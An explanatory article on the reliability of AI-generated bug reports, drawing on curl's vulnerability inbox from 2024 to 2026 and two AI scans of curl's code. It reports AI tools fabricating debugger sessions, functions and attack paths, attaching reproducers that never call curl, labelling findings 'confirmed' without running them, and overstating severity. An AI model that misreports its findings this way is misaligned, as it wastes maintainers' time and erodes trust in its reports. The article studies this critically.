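# The reliability of confident AI-written bug reports and review comments

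## What a bug report claims and what it takes to check it

A bug report is a message telling the people responsible for a piece of software that something in it does not work as it should. On open-source projects anyone may send one, normally through a public tracker, or through a private channel if the bug looks like a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use). Maintainers, who decide what counts as a bug and what gets fixed, either read the reports themselves or have colleagues triage them first, which means sorting them into real, not real, duplicate, and in need of more information. A review comment is the same kind of claim made earlier, when someone reads new code before it joins the project and says that a particular line is wrong.

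AI systems now write some of this material. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, found AI involvement in 0.7% of the bug reports that 101 open-source projects received in 2024, and in 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. The reports with AI involvement were longer than the others (a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636) and left out less of the information maintainers need. Whether they were true is a separate question, and it is slightly awkward to ask because a single report usually contains several claims.

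### Six claims in one report

Take an invented report on a library that reads image files. The reporter writes that a certain file makes the library write past the end of a block of memory, that the cause is a missing length check at a given line, that an attacker could use this to run code on a victim's machine, that the severity is critical, and that the attached two-line patch cures it. A reviewer can accept or reject at least six things here:

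1. The failure happens.
2. Someone using the software in a supported way can trigger it.
3. The stated cause is the right one.
4. The bug is a security flaw.
5. It is as severe as the reporter says.
6. The proposed fix works.

A bug report makes several claims, and each can be true even if the next is false. A library may crash when a program calls it in a way that its documentation rules out, but then the caller is at fault. curl, a project that maintains a widely used tool and library for transferring data, guarantees proper behaviour only for documented use, so it probably won't count such a crash as a security problem. According to *The life of a curl security bug* (2017), the security team first asks whether the reported behaviour is a bug, documented behaviour or misuse, and only then asks about the risk to users.

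People also misinterpret real failures. Liu and colleagues found that, in reports maintainers had accepted as valid, the maintainers rejected or corrected 32.65% of the technical claims, meaning specific assertions about cause, behaviour, execution path or security impact. A language model classified the claims, and human reviewers settled disagreements between it and a second model. It is unclear from the paper whether the figure covers all valid reports or only those with AI involvement. Either way, a maintainer who confirms a bug does not necessarily accept the report's explanation of it.

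A correctly diagnosed bug is not necessarily a vulnerability. curl's maintainers use the label "just a bug" for a real defect that someone has reported as a vulnerability. If a malicious server can crash curl by making it follow a null pointer, they will usually treat that as an ordinary defect, because such a server can do comparable harm by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data. The Linux kernel project takes the same view of bugs that need a maliciously crafted file-system image, since mounting a disk already requires an administrator's privileges. These distinctions are partly conventions, and a reporter who knows the code but not the project's conventions will get the fourth claim wrong quite often. According to *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's reporting rules, most bugs that reach the project's security team are regular bugs.

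The severity of a flaw must be judged separately. curl rates a security flaw as low if it is very hard to trigger, and it does not accept the numerical scores that other organisations give its flaws. Problems of high or critical severity stay private until a fix ships, while curl asks reporters to take the rest to the public tracker. An inflated rating therefore puts a report through the private process, which is more demanding. The Linux kernel rules single out AI-generated reports for inventing theoretical consequences, and ask for verifiable statements about what a user can gain.

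The sixth claim, that the proposed fix is correct, can be false even when the other five are true. A patch may stop one crash without fixing the underlying mistake, or break something that worked. In the valid reports that Liu and colleagues examined, maintainers rejected or corrected 33.76% of proposed fixes. The Linux kernel project still welcomes tested fixes that turn out to be wrong, because they help maintainers understand the bug.

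Not all of the six depend on the ones before them. A reporter can be wrong about the cause of a bug but right that it is dangerous. A *valid report* is one whose bug the maintainers accept as real, whatever they think of the reported cause, severity or fix. A *confirmed vulnerability* is a valid report whose bug they also accept as a security flaw.

### The evidence, from weakest to strongest

Prose alone is the weakest support for a bug report. A description of how a program could reach a bad state is a hypothesis, useful mainly for showing a reviewer where to look. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, guidance for the engineers who triage security reports on the code base behind Google's Chrome browser, warns that AI systems invent execution sequences that cannot occur in practice. It instructs triagers never to accept an AI report's claim that a flaw is reachable without other evidence.

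Cited code lines are better, since a reviewer can check within a minute that the line exists and reads as quoted. This check already catches some reports, since invented names of functions, classes and files are on Chromium's list of warning signs. But a line alone doesn't show which values reach it when the program runs. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-generated report to Browser-use, software that lets AI agents operate a web browser, which warned of an attack through a variable holding a web address. The variable existed, but it held a fixed GitHub address that no attacker controlled. They also describe a report to OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, whose sender had used Anthropic's model Claude. The report identified a check for missing keys whose logic was reversed, contrary to the comment in the code. The maintainer agreed and promised a fix and a test. Cited lines can be enough when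 the mistake is visible in the code itself, but not when the claim depends on what input an attacker can supply.

A pasted log, meaning the messages a program printed, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reporter's own test program may have printed those messages regardless of what the software under test was doing. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, advice for AI systems that look for bugs in the browser, therefore forbids logging in a demonstration and states that the project will ignore log messages as potentially misleading.

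A stack trace lists the function calls that were in progress when a program failed. A reviewer can compare it with the source code to see whether those functions could have called one another in that order. A stack trace is most useful when it comes from a sanitiser, a checking tool that a compiler builds into a test copy of a program. The sanitiser stops the program at a memory error, such as a read past the end of a block of memory or the use of a block the program has already freed, and prints the kind of error and the stack trace.

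The developers of Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, the sanitiser that Chromium's triagers ask for, do not expect it to produce false positives, so a genuine trace from it is nearly conclusive evidence that a memory error occurred in that run. The trace does not show whether the run used the software in a supported way, and a reader cannot tell from pasted text whether the trace is genuine. Even a genuine trace may not persuade maintainers. When Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of their own, maintainers rejected one because its failures appeared only with sanitisers switched on.

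A reproducer is an input, command or small program meant to make the failure happen again. For a security flaw, it is called a proof of concept. It can be checked more directly than prose or logs, because a reviewer can run it and see whether the failure occurs. The Linux kernel project wants a reproducer to include both a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it happened. Until someone runs it, a reproducer doesn't show that the bug exists, and Chromium's triagers have seen some that contain no code at all or call functions that do not exist.

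Some reproducers run but don't demonstrate what the report claims. Under Chromium's general triage guide, *Security Shepherd*, neither a crashing unit test nor a script that makes the browser print strange values is enough evidence. The demonstration has to match the claim. For example, Chromium suggests that a reporter who claims one website can read another's data could show the first site obtaining text that the second displays only to visitors with the right cookies.

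The strongest evidence is a reproducer that someone other than the reporter has rerun with the same result. This settles the first claim on the list, and also the second if the reproducer enters the program through a supported route, but it leaves the others open. Chromium distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows that a bug is present, from an exploit, which uses the bug to do harm. It also keeps a list of crashes that are not security bugs, however easy they are to trigger. Someone still has to read the code to judge the cause. Judging the fix requires applying it, rerunning the reproducer and then checking that nothing else broke.

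All this takes time, so triagers don't do it for every report. Chromium receives hundreds of security reports a week on average and has two people on triage duty at a time. They first skim a report for plausibility, then check whether the necessary evidence is attached, and then estimate the bug's severity. They try to reproduce the bug only if it seems to be of medium severity or worse.

### Precision, and what it is a share of

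*Precision* is the share of reported problems that are real. The figure means little without its denominator. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, and the maintainers accept 30 as real bugs, reject 20, and never give a clear verdict on the other 50. Precision is 30% of all reports, or 60% of those with a verdict. If all 50 undecided reports were real bugs, precision would be 80% of all reports. If 10 of the 30 accepted bugs are vulnerabilities, someone who counts only vulnerabilities will report a precision of 10% of all reports, or 20% of those with a verdict.

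The gap can be just as wide in real data. Liu and colleagues class verdicts on bug reports as valid, invalid or uncertain. For bugs that an AI system noticed first, they counted 25.51% of all reports as valid, but 67.79% of those judged either valid or invalid. The higher figure would describe the whole group only if the uncertain reports would split the same way as the decided ones, and there is little reason to assume they would. Maintainers may quickly reject obviously wrong reports and leave difficult but valid ones open, or they may confirm obvious crashes and leave vague reports unresolved.

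Decided cases are also imperfect evidence of whether a report was correct. Chromium's triagers close reports that lack evidence and lean towards closing when in doubt, so they reject some reports that nobody tested. They also accept low-severity bugs without trying to reproduce them. Rates can also differ in what their numerators count. Curl's rate, which fell below 5% and then recovered to around 16% by April 2026, counted confirmed vulnerabilities, a stricter measure than valid reports.

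### Why good writing stopped being a clue

Maintainers used to be able to judge whether a reported bug was real partly by how the report was written. Clear structure, correct terminology and a full account of the circumstances took effort and some understanding, and people with a real bug were more likely to supply them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much these signs should raise a maintainer's estimate that the bug is real, and how they can stop being informative.

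All the numbers in this example are invented. Let 15% of incoming reports be valid, and let a polished text accompany 80% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones. Of 1,000 reports, 150 are valid and 850 are not. The polished ones number 120 among the valid and 170 among the invalid, so the chance that a polished report is valid is

120 / (120 + 170) ≈ 41%.

Of the 710 unpolished reports, 30 (about 4%) describe real bugs. A busy maintainer could set all 710 aside and miss only those 30.

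If AI makes every report equally polished, polish is as common among invalid reports as among valid ones, and a polished report has the same 15% chance of being valid as any other. Polish then no longer helps the maintainer tell the two groups apart, and there are no sloppy reports left to dismiss quickly.

How much a sign tells a maintainer depends on the ratio between how often it accompanies valid reports and how often it accompanies invalid ones. For polish, that ratio was four to one before AI and one to one after. Suppose a working reproducer comes with 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones (it may, for example, trigger a real crash through unsupported use). The ratio is then nine to one, and a working reproducer raises the chance that a report is valid from 15% to 135 / (135 + 85), or about 61%. But if AI tools let senders attach something that merely looks like a reproducer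 to half of all invalid reports, an attachment raises the chance only to 24% until the maintainer runs it and confirms that it works.

For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) surveyed developers and users of three large open-source projects and received 466 responses. Most developers found steps to reproduce, stack traces and test cases helpful, and these were the hardest for users to provide. That difficulty is probably part of why they were evidence that a report was true.

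Among actual reports, Liu and colleagues found no clear link between validity and the use of AI to write the report, but reports in which AI had helped with reproduction and testing had 2.25 times the odds of being valid. Across all decided reports, with or without AI, the odds of being valid were 1.59 times as high for reports with full and concrete information as for those with middling information. So the form of a report may still carry some information where it reflects facts that the sender had to collect.

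### Confident wording and measured confidence

A report can sound certain even when it isn't based on any estimate of probability. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence prove true. Measuring it requires checking many claims that have stated probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the share of claims that prove true. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 200 findings and only 120 (60%) are real, it is overconfident on that kind of finding, though it might be well calibrated on another.

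Words such as "confirmed" or "critical" do not allow this comparison until someone has counted how often the claims they describe were right. For example, the Browser-use report labelled its mistaken attack scenario "Validated" and announced ten findings left after a "23.1% false positive reduction". That figure is the share of candidates the tool discarded, and it does not show how many of the remaining ten were true.

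Good calibration would not be enough for triage either. A model that gave every report in the invented inbox a 15% chance of being valid would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not help a maintainer decide which report to open first.

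## Vulnerability reports sent to curl, 2024 to 2026

curl has many billions of installations, but only six people judge its vulnerability reports, and they do so as volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has been writing about the effect of AI on its inbox since January 2024. From 2019 until January 2026 the project also ran a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive vulnerability reports. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops*.

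Stenberg says that in earlier years more than 15% of all reports submitted to curl as vulnerabilities were confirmed. He puts the share below 5% from 2025 and at 15% to 16% by April 2026.

### A false report, from claim to closure

One of the first entries on Stenberg's public list of worthless AI-written reports reached curl on 28 December 2023. In *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), a HackerOne user called hackers_ warned of a flaw in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. The user claimed that curl copied a random value into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit, so a value that was too long could overwrite adjacent memory and perhaps let an attacker run code. The report listed the severity as high.

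The main evidence was a link to an exact line of curl's source that used a copying function C programmers know to be risky. The user also listed steps to reproduce the problem, but supplied no input or program to run. The last step, observing that the function lacked a proper length check, only repeated the claim. The report also included a suggested replacement for the line and a link to a catalogue entry on this type of error.

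The claim fails because an attacker cannot choose the value. In the WebSocket protocol, the client, in this case curl, always generates it from 16 random bytes. Stenberg could not find an overflow in the code, so he asked the reporter where and how it would happen. One of the answers began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", although it was addressed to the triager. The answers did not establish that there was an overflow, and the team closed the report as not applicable.

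This report took more work to reject because it was better presented. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg compares it with an earlier false report whose sender had said it came from Bard, then Google's chatbot. That admission helped the team close the earlier case without much research.

Some later false reports included evidence that looked stronger. Stenberg's list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries by November 2025, and the title of one of the last mentions both a proof of concept and sanitiser output. Another, from September 2025, claimed that a flaw in curl's handling of cookies let an attacker run code. The reporter attached a program to prove it, but the program never called curl's library. When the team pointed this out, the reporter politely agreed, withdrew the claim and offered to send a program that did use curl. Stenberg's *[Daniel's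 week] September 19, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, counted two reports of this kind in one week.

He has also shown audiences a report of a fault in a function that did not exist. The sender had made up the debugger session, the crash and the register contents (the values in the processor when the program crashed).

### More reports, fewer real ones

curl was not alone in this. In December 2024 Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several open-source projects, warned of an uptick in "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated security reports", as ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) recalls. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent what the team judged to be AI slop, his term for worthless AI-written material. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the announcement on his blog. Stenberg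 added that he had yet to see a single valid security report made with AI help.

Through early July of that year, curl received about two reports a week. About 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg estimated that about 20% were AI slop. Three or four of the team's seven members worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. At a 5% rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.

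The 20% is an estimate, much rougher than the confirmed rate, because Stenberg has to judge both that a report is worthless and that an AI wrote it. He noted in the same post that "human slop" was increasing too, and that he often suspected AI was behind it but couldn't tell. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), slides for a talk, he put the share at 30% to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

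AI slop could explain much more of the fall in the confirmed rate under the higher of these estimates than under the lower one. If 20% of reports were slop and 5% were vulnerabilities, removing all the slop would raise the confirmed rate only to about 6% (5 out of 80). Most of the fall from 15% would then have some other cause, such as people submitting minor defects or documented behaviour. If 70% were slop, removing it would raise the rate to about 17% (5 out of 30), so slop could explain the whole fall. Stenberg's figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

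Although much of what arrived in the inbox was worthless, curl also received good reports during this period. The September email with the complaint about test programs that did not use curl also included praise for several "super accurate and detailed" reports, most of them from one researcher, Joshua Rogers. Most of the real problems were benign, and the team fixed them as ordinary bugs. By February 2026 the team had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI tools, and Stenberg was working with companies that build such tools.

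### The end of the bounty and the return to HackerOne

curl received seven reports within sixteen hours at the start of one week in January 2026. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, some described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. By then curl had received twenty reports that year, more than one a day.

The project ended the bounty on 31 January. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open-source software, reproduced Stenberg's three reasons: AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who seemed more interested in finding fault with curl than in helping to improve it. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, and that serious researchers would keep sending theirs.

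At the same time, curl moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*. From 1 March, the project accepted reports on HackerOne again, still without offering a reward.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem in the reports that arrived after the return, that the confirmed rate was back to its 2024 level or slightly above it, and that almost every report now showed signs of AI use. He inferred the AI use from the wording and from very detailed duplicates, since reporters rarely said which tool they had used. The Swedish electronics trade paper Elektroniktidningen adds, in *Nödrop*, that another 30% of reports described ordinary bugs.

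The table shows these rates with the volume of reports. The yearly totals are calculated from the stated pace. The 2024 row relies on Stenberg (2026), whose *curl up 2026 summary* put the rate of reports in May 2026 at four to five times that of 2024.

| Period | Pace of reports | Reports per year at that pace | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
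| 2024 | one every four or five days | about 80 | about 15% | about 12 |
| 2025 | one every 50 hours | about 175 | below 5% | fewer than 9 |
| April 2026 | one a day | about 365 | 15–16% | about 57 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports doubled, while the number of vulnerabilities did not rise and may have fallen. In 2026 both rose, and vulnerabilities rose much faster. In April Stenberg forecast that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year.

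If the April rate covers only the seven or so weeks since curl returned to HackerOne, it is based on about 50 reports, about eight of which were vulnerabilities. A sample of that size is compatible with a long-run rate between roughly 8% and 28%. The rate therefore probably did recover from 5%, but the sample is too small to show that it returned exactly to its 2024 level.

The higher rate did not mean fewer dead ends. More than half of the reports in April were neither vulnerabilities (15% to 16%) nor ordinary bugs (30%). At one report a day, that is about 200 dead ends a year, more than all the reports curl received in 2025. The April post does not break them down, but some were probably duplicates of real bugs, and others may have accurately described behaviour that the reporter mistook for a flaw.

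The load kept growing, and curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. The release of 14 October, described in Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*, fixed 24 vulnerabilities after a six-week development cycle, compared with 81 found through the bounty in about six years. Some of the 24 may have come from companies that scan curl's code, so the total does not directly measure the reports arriving in curl's inbox. Later that month, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reported about ten new submissions a day over a weekend and the days that followed. Because of that surge, curl now sends low- and medium-severity reports to its public tracker.

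When people advised Stenberg to ignore AI reports, he answered that this would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he described the reports as typically accurate, far too long, and often accompanied by good reproducers. He wrote that slop had been practically gone since the spring, but that AI, like human reporters, was still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs and at judging severity.

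He also wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. Without reports written by people alone for comparison, curl's recent rates can't show whether AI-assisted reports do better or worse.

### What could have raised the rate

The change of platform is the weakest explanation. curl received both the bad reports and the good ones through HackerOne, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could account for the difference. The month on GitHub may have driven away some people who regularly sent worthless reports. But HackerOne users can open new accounts, which is also why Stenberg had little faith in bans.

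Ending the reward is a more plausible cause of at least part of the change. It should discourage people who send guesses in the hope of being paid, and the improvement came soon afterwards. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since it ended. This is weak evidence, since people who only wanted money would mostly have stayed away without asking.

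However, discouraging guesses by ending the reward can't explain the whole recovery. If that had been the only change, curl would still have received nine real vulnerabilities a year, and they would have made up 15% of reports only if the total had fallen to about 60. Instead, the total rose to about 365 a year, and real vulnerabilities arrived at more than six times the earlier rate. Withdrawing a payment is unlikely to have caused that increase in real vulnerabilities reported.

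Better tools would contribute to the shift, and Stenberg considers them the main cause. The best evidence is that other projects saw the same shift without making curl's decisions about money or platform. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they had seen it too. He called the poll unscientific, and people who recognised the trend had more reason to reply than those who didn't.

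Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, gave a similar account in March 2026. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI as it's actually useful now*, he said that the kernel had been getting AI slop until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". He did not know whether the tools had improved or more people had started looking. He had also tried a deliberately crude prompt, which produced 60 reported problems with fixes. He judged that about two thirds of the patches were right, and that the rest were wrong but still pointed to a fairly real problem.

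By his account, the kernel's change came in about February, within weeks of the end of curl's bounty. The timing at curl alone therefore does not show whether reports improved because of better tools or because the reward ended. Other projects saw improvement without curl's change of policy, which is some evidence that better tools contributed.

Duplicate reports also suggest that the findings depend largely on the tools. If they depended mainly on individual skill, many reporters would be unlikely to send the same bug within days of each other. Yet curl now receives very detailed duplicates, and in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...* also cites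 Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March 2026. Most were valid, but a duplicate of a valid report still takes up a maintainer's time without leading to a new fix.

In the same month, however, GitHub's security team was still receiving a great many reports that lacked a proof of concept or described attacks that proved implausible when checked, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). GitHub's reporters had access to the same models as curl's, but GitHub pays for vulnerabilities, and perhaps the reward still attracted guesses. GitHub also differs from curl in many other ways, including how much of its code outsiders can read, so this is only weak evidence that ending the bounty helped curl.

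The remaining explanation is that reporters now test their findings before sending them. Stenberg's remarks on good reproducers fit this, as does Liu and colleagues' finding that validity was higher where AI had helped with reproduction and testing. But this explanation is hard to separate from better tools, because building a reproducer used to be difficult and now takes, in Stenberg's words, "just a prompt or two". A careless reporter with a 2026 tool may send a working test that only a careful one would have written in 2024. To separate the two explanations, curl would need to record which reports came with a working reproducer, then check whether the confirmed rate had also risen among those without one.

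## Two AI scans of curl, checked finding by finding

curl's maintainers normally see only the findings that reporters choose to send, so the confirmed rate of the inbox depends on the senders as well as on their tools. Two scans of curl's code in 2026 allow a more direct test. Each produced a single list of claimed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers gave a verdict on every item.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

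In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first. Open-source projects could apply through the Linux Foundation. Daniel Stenberg signed a contract for access, but it was delayed for weeks, and in the end someone who already had the model scanned curl for him. Stenberg (2026) chose not to name that person in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

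The report reached him on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines, essentially all of curl's production code, and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. The team counted three as false positives because curl's documentation already describes those shortcomings, and it considered the fifth just a bug.

According to the report's note on method, AI sub-agents read the source files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate finding against the source code before recording it. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the system that produced a finding had looked at the code again. The note does not mention running curl to reproduce the failures. A second reading can catch a misread line, but it is less likely to catch a mistake about what curl guarantees its users, which was the mistake in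 three of the five findings.

The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So the findings with the more confident label were wrong more often than the others. Some of that is to be expected, because a vulnerability has to be a bug that an attacker can exploit, so a claim of one can be wrong in more ways. That would explain the finding that was just a bug, but not the three that the team did not consider bugs.

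Five findings are enough to show that the label was unreliable, though not how unreliable. If "confirmed" had meant a 90% chance of being right, and the findings were independent of one another, the chance of the team accepting at most one of them would have been

5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. If it had meant a 50% chance, that result would have come up almost one time in five.

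### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans important open-source projects. The company described the scanner's output as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" and named Mythos among the models it uses, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Anthropic also warned that the reports might overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

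Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, enrolled the project at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email arrived with a subject line announcing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. The scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Each finding came with a report and reproducers, and many had a suggested patch. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) on 18 November.

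Stenberg filed the 45 reports as separate public issues over several days, to soften the impact on the team. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium. They judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs.

The last finding called curl's correct approach a flaw and recommended an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. Stenberg does not describe the code, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program rejects any input longer than the memory set aside for it. A report claims that the comparison is backwards, and its patch makes the program reject short inputs and accept long ones. A maintainer who applied the patch without checking it would introduce a memory error into safe code.

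The report to OpenSSL described earlier also claimed that a check had its logic reversed, and in that case the maintainer agreed. A reviewer couldn't tell from the writing which report was correct and which was wrong, so someone had to work out what the code was supposed to do.

### Real problems and real vulnerabilities

The table gives the verdicts on both scans. A "real problem" here is a finding that the maintainers accepted as a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

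| Verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Just a bug | 1 | 36 |
| Documented behaviour or not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse of the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Real problems, as a share of all claims | 40% | 91% |
| Vulnerabilities, as a share of all claims | 20% | 11% |

Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 findings pointed to something wrong, but only five were the vulnerabilities they were supposed to be. Four of those five (9% of all findings) also had the right severity rating.

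These counts are small, so the underlying rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of rates that fit a small sample, is 79% to 96% for the 41 real problems, 5% to 23% for the five vulnerabilities, and 4% to 62% for the Mythos scan's one vulnerability in five. These ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats each finding as independent. One wrong assumption about curl's conventions could lead a scanner to repeat the same mistake in a dozen reports.

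The combined rate for the two scans, six vulnerabilities in 50 claims (12%), describes neither one. A person directed the first scan and passed on a short list of findings, while the second, OSS Scanner, was an automatic service that sent 45 findings without human review. Both the code and curl's standard for a vulnerability changed in the six months between the scans. The results also differ, because if both scans had the same underlying rate of real problems, a share as low as the first scan's two in five would occur less than 2% of the time. OSS Scanner supplied nine tenths of the claims, so it almost entirely determines the combined rate.

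According to Stenberg, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in the earlier part of 2026 turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities. Ordinarily, about 15% are confirmed as vulnerabilities, so about 58% of the reports pointed to a real problem, compared with 91% of OSS Scanner's. Among the reports that pointed to a real problem, about 26% of the ordinary ones were vulnerabilities (15 out of 58), compared with 12% of OSS Scanner's (5 out of 41).

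So the scanner was better than the usual reporter at finding real faults in curl, but worse at recognising which were security flaws. Stenberg drew much the same conclusion: the reports were of high quality but classed findings as vulnerabilities far too readily. Duplicates may explain part of the scanner's advantage in finding real faults, since they are common in the inbox and should be rare in a single scan.

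The scanner's mistakes about severity were mostly small. It rated 44 of its findings as low-severity vulnerabilities, curl's lowest category, and the team judged most of them to be ordinary bugs. This error is much milder than the invented attacks of 2024 and 2025, but it still matters because a low-severity vulnerability takes a good deal more work to handle than an ordinary bug.

### What the reproducers could not settle

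Stenberg doesn't say how many of the scanner's reproducers worked, but most of the verdicts probably didn't depend on that. The team accepted 36 of the findings as real bugs but didn't consider them security flaws.

His account of recent reports in general explains how this happens. The options and functions in curl's library can be combined in an almost endless number of ways. In October he complained of AI models that put together "crazy sequences or option combinations" until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would make those calls in that order. In other cases the unexpected thing happens every time, so a programmer who wrote such code would notice it immediately.

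A reproducer for such a bug is a program that makes those calls. Even if it triggers the failure on every attempt, curl's team can still reply that no user is exposed to the bug. To demonstrate a vulnerability, the reporter would also have to show a plausible program that makes the calls and an attacker who gains something from it. Stenberg wrote that the problems in the 45 reports were also theoretical compared with those that users run into and report.

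The same scanner also produced a more serious finding, with a demonstration closer to that standard. Before curl enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in how curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that web browsers and servers use. A malicious server can interrupt an upload so that curl keeps a pointer to memory it has already freed. Under the right conditions, data from the server is then written to that memory, and curl runs code the attacker chooses.

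A user only had to upload a file of roughly the right size to a malicious server to be exposed to this flaw, without making any strange sequence of calls. The report included a complete software environment in which the team could reproduce the attack, and Stenberg recommends both to anyone interested. The curl team rated the flaw high, its second most serious level, and fixed it in the October release. They did not rate it critical because an attacker would also need to know a great deal about the victim's system, and an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

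The 45 findings therefore leave out the most serious flaw the scanner is known to have found in curl. Including it would raise the confirmed share only to 6 of 46 (13%). A project deciding whether to accept such scans should probably give this flaw far more weight than one finding in 46, since one flaw that lets an attacker run code can matter more to users than dozens of minor ones.

### How far to trust the verdicts

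curl had recently made its standard stricter. The team decided to raise the requirements for low severity gradually, and it now treats more of the unlikely cases as just bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Even within November the line seems to have been hard to hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gave an interim count, after 34 assessments, of six low-severity vulnerabilities. The final count was five, so the team apparently changed its mind about at least one.

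The comparison with the inbox gives a rough idea of how much the stricter standard would have to explain. If OSS Scanner's 41 real problems had divided between vulnerabilities and other bugs as those in ordinary reports did, about 11 would have been vulnerabilities, six more than the team accepted. The stricter standard could quite possibly have demoted six of the other 36, which would account for the whole difference between the scanner and ordinary reporters in telling vulnerabilities from other bugs. But even 11 confirmed vulnerabilities would be only 24% of the 45 announced in the email, so the stricter standard is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the number announced and the number accepted.

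The project is also judging its own code. For each confirmed vulnerability, it has to date the flaw, write a detailed advisory and discuss the problem with the reporter, and this work takes up much of Stenberg's day. He has said he means to decline more reports when the problem does not hurt users. curl's reputation for security also matters to the project, partly because some of the maintainers sell support for curl.

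Anyone can object to a verdict in curl's public tracker, and Stenberg has asked people to do so. The organisations that issue CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities, also have an appeals process. If curl refuses a number to a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one. Two weeks is too short to tell whether objections or appeals will change many verdicts.

The 91% is more trustworthy than the 11%, given the team's possible bias. The team itself decides which bugs count as vulnerabilities, and it has reasons to deny that a bug is a vulnerability. It has little reason to accept a false report as a bug, since that only creates work.

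Outside reviewers may draw that line differently. Anthropic (2026) reports a true positive rate of 94.2% for findings that security firms reviewed, counting real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix because they fall outside the project's security assumptions. By that definition, many of the 36 bugs might well have counted as true positives. curl's 91% is the closer comparison to that rate, although the firms reviewed different findings in different software.

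### Does it matter that curl is so well tested?

Stenberg concluded from the Mythos result that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more or better problems than earlier tools. Three of those tools, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that many more easy bugs remained when the first tools were run.

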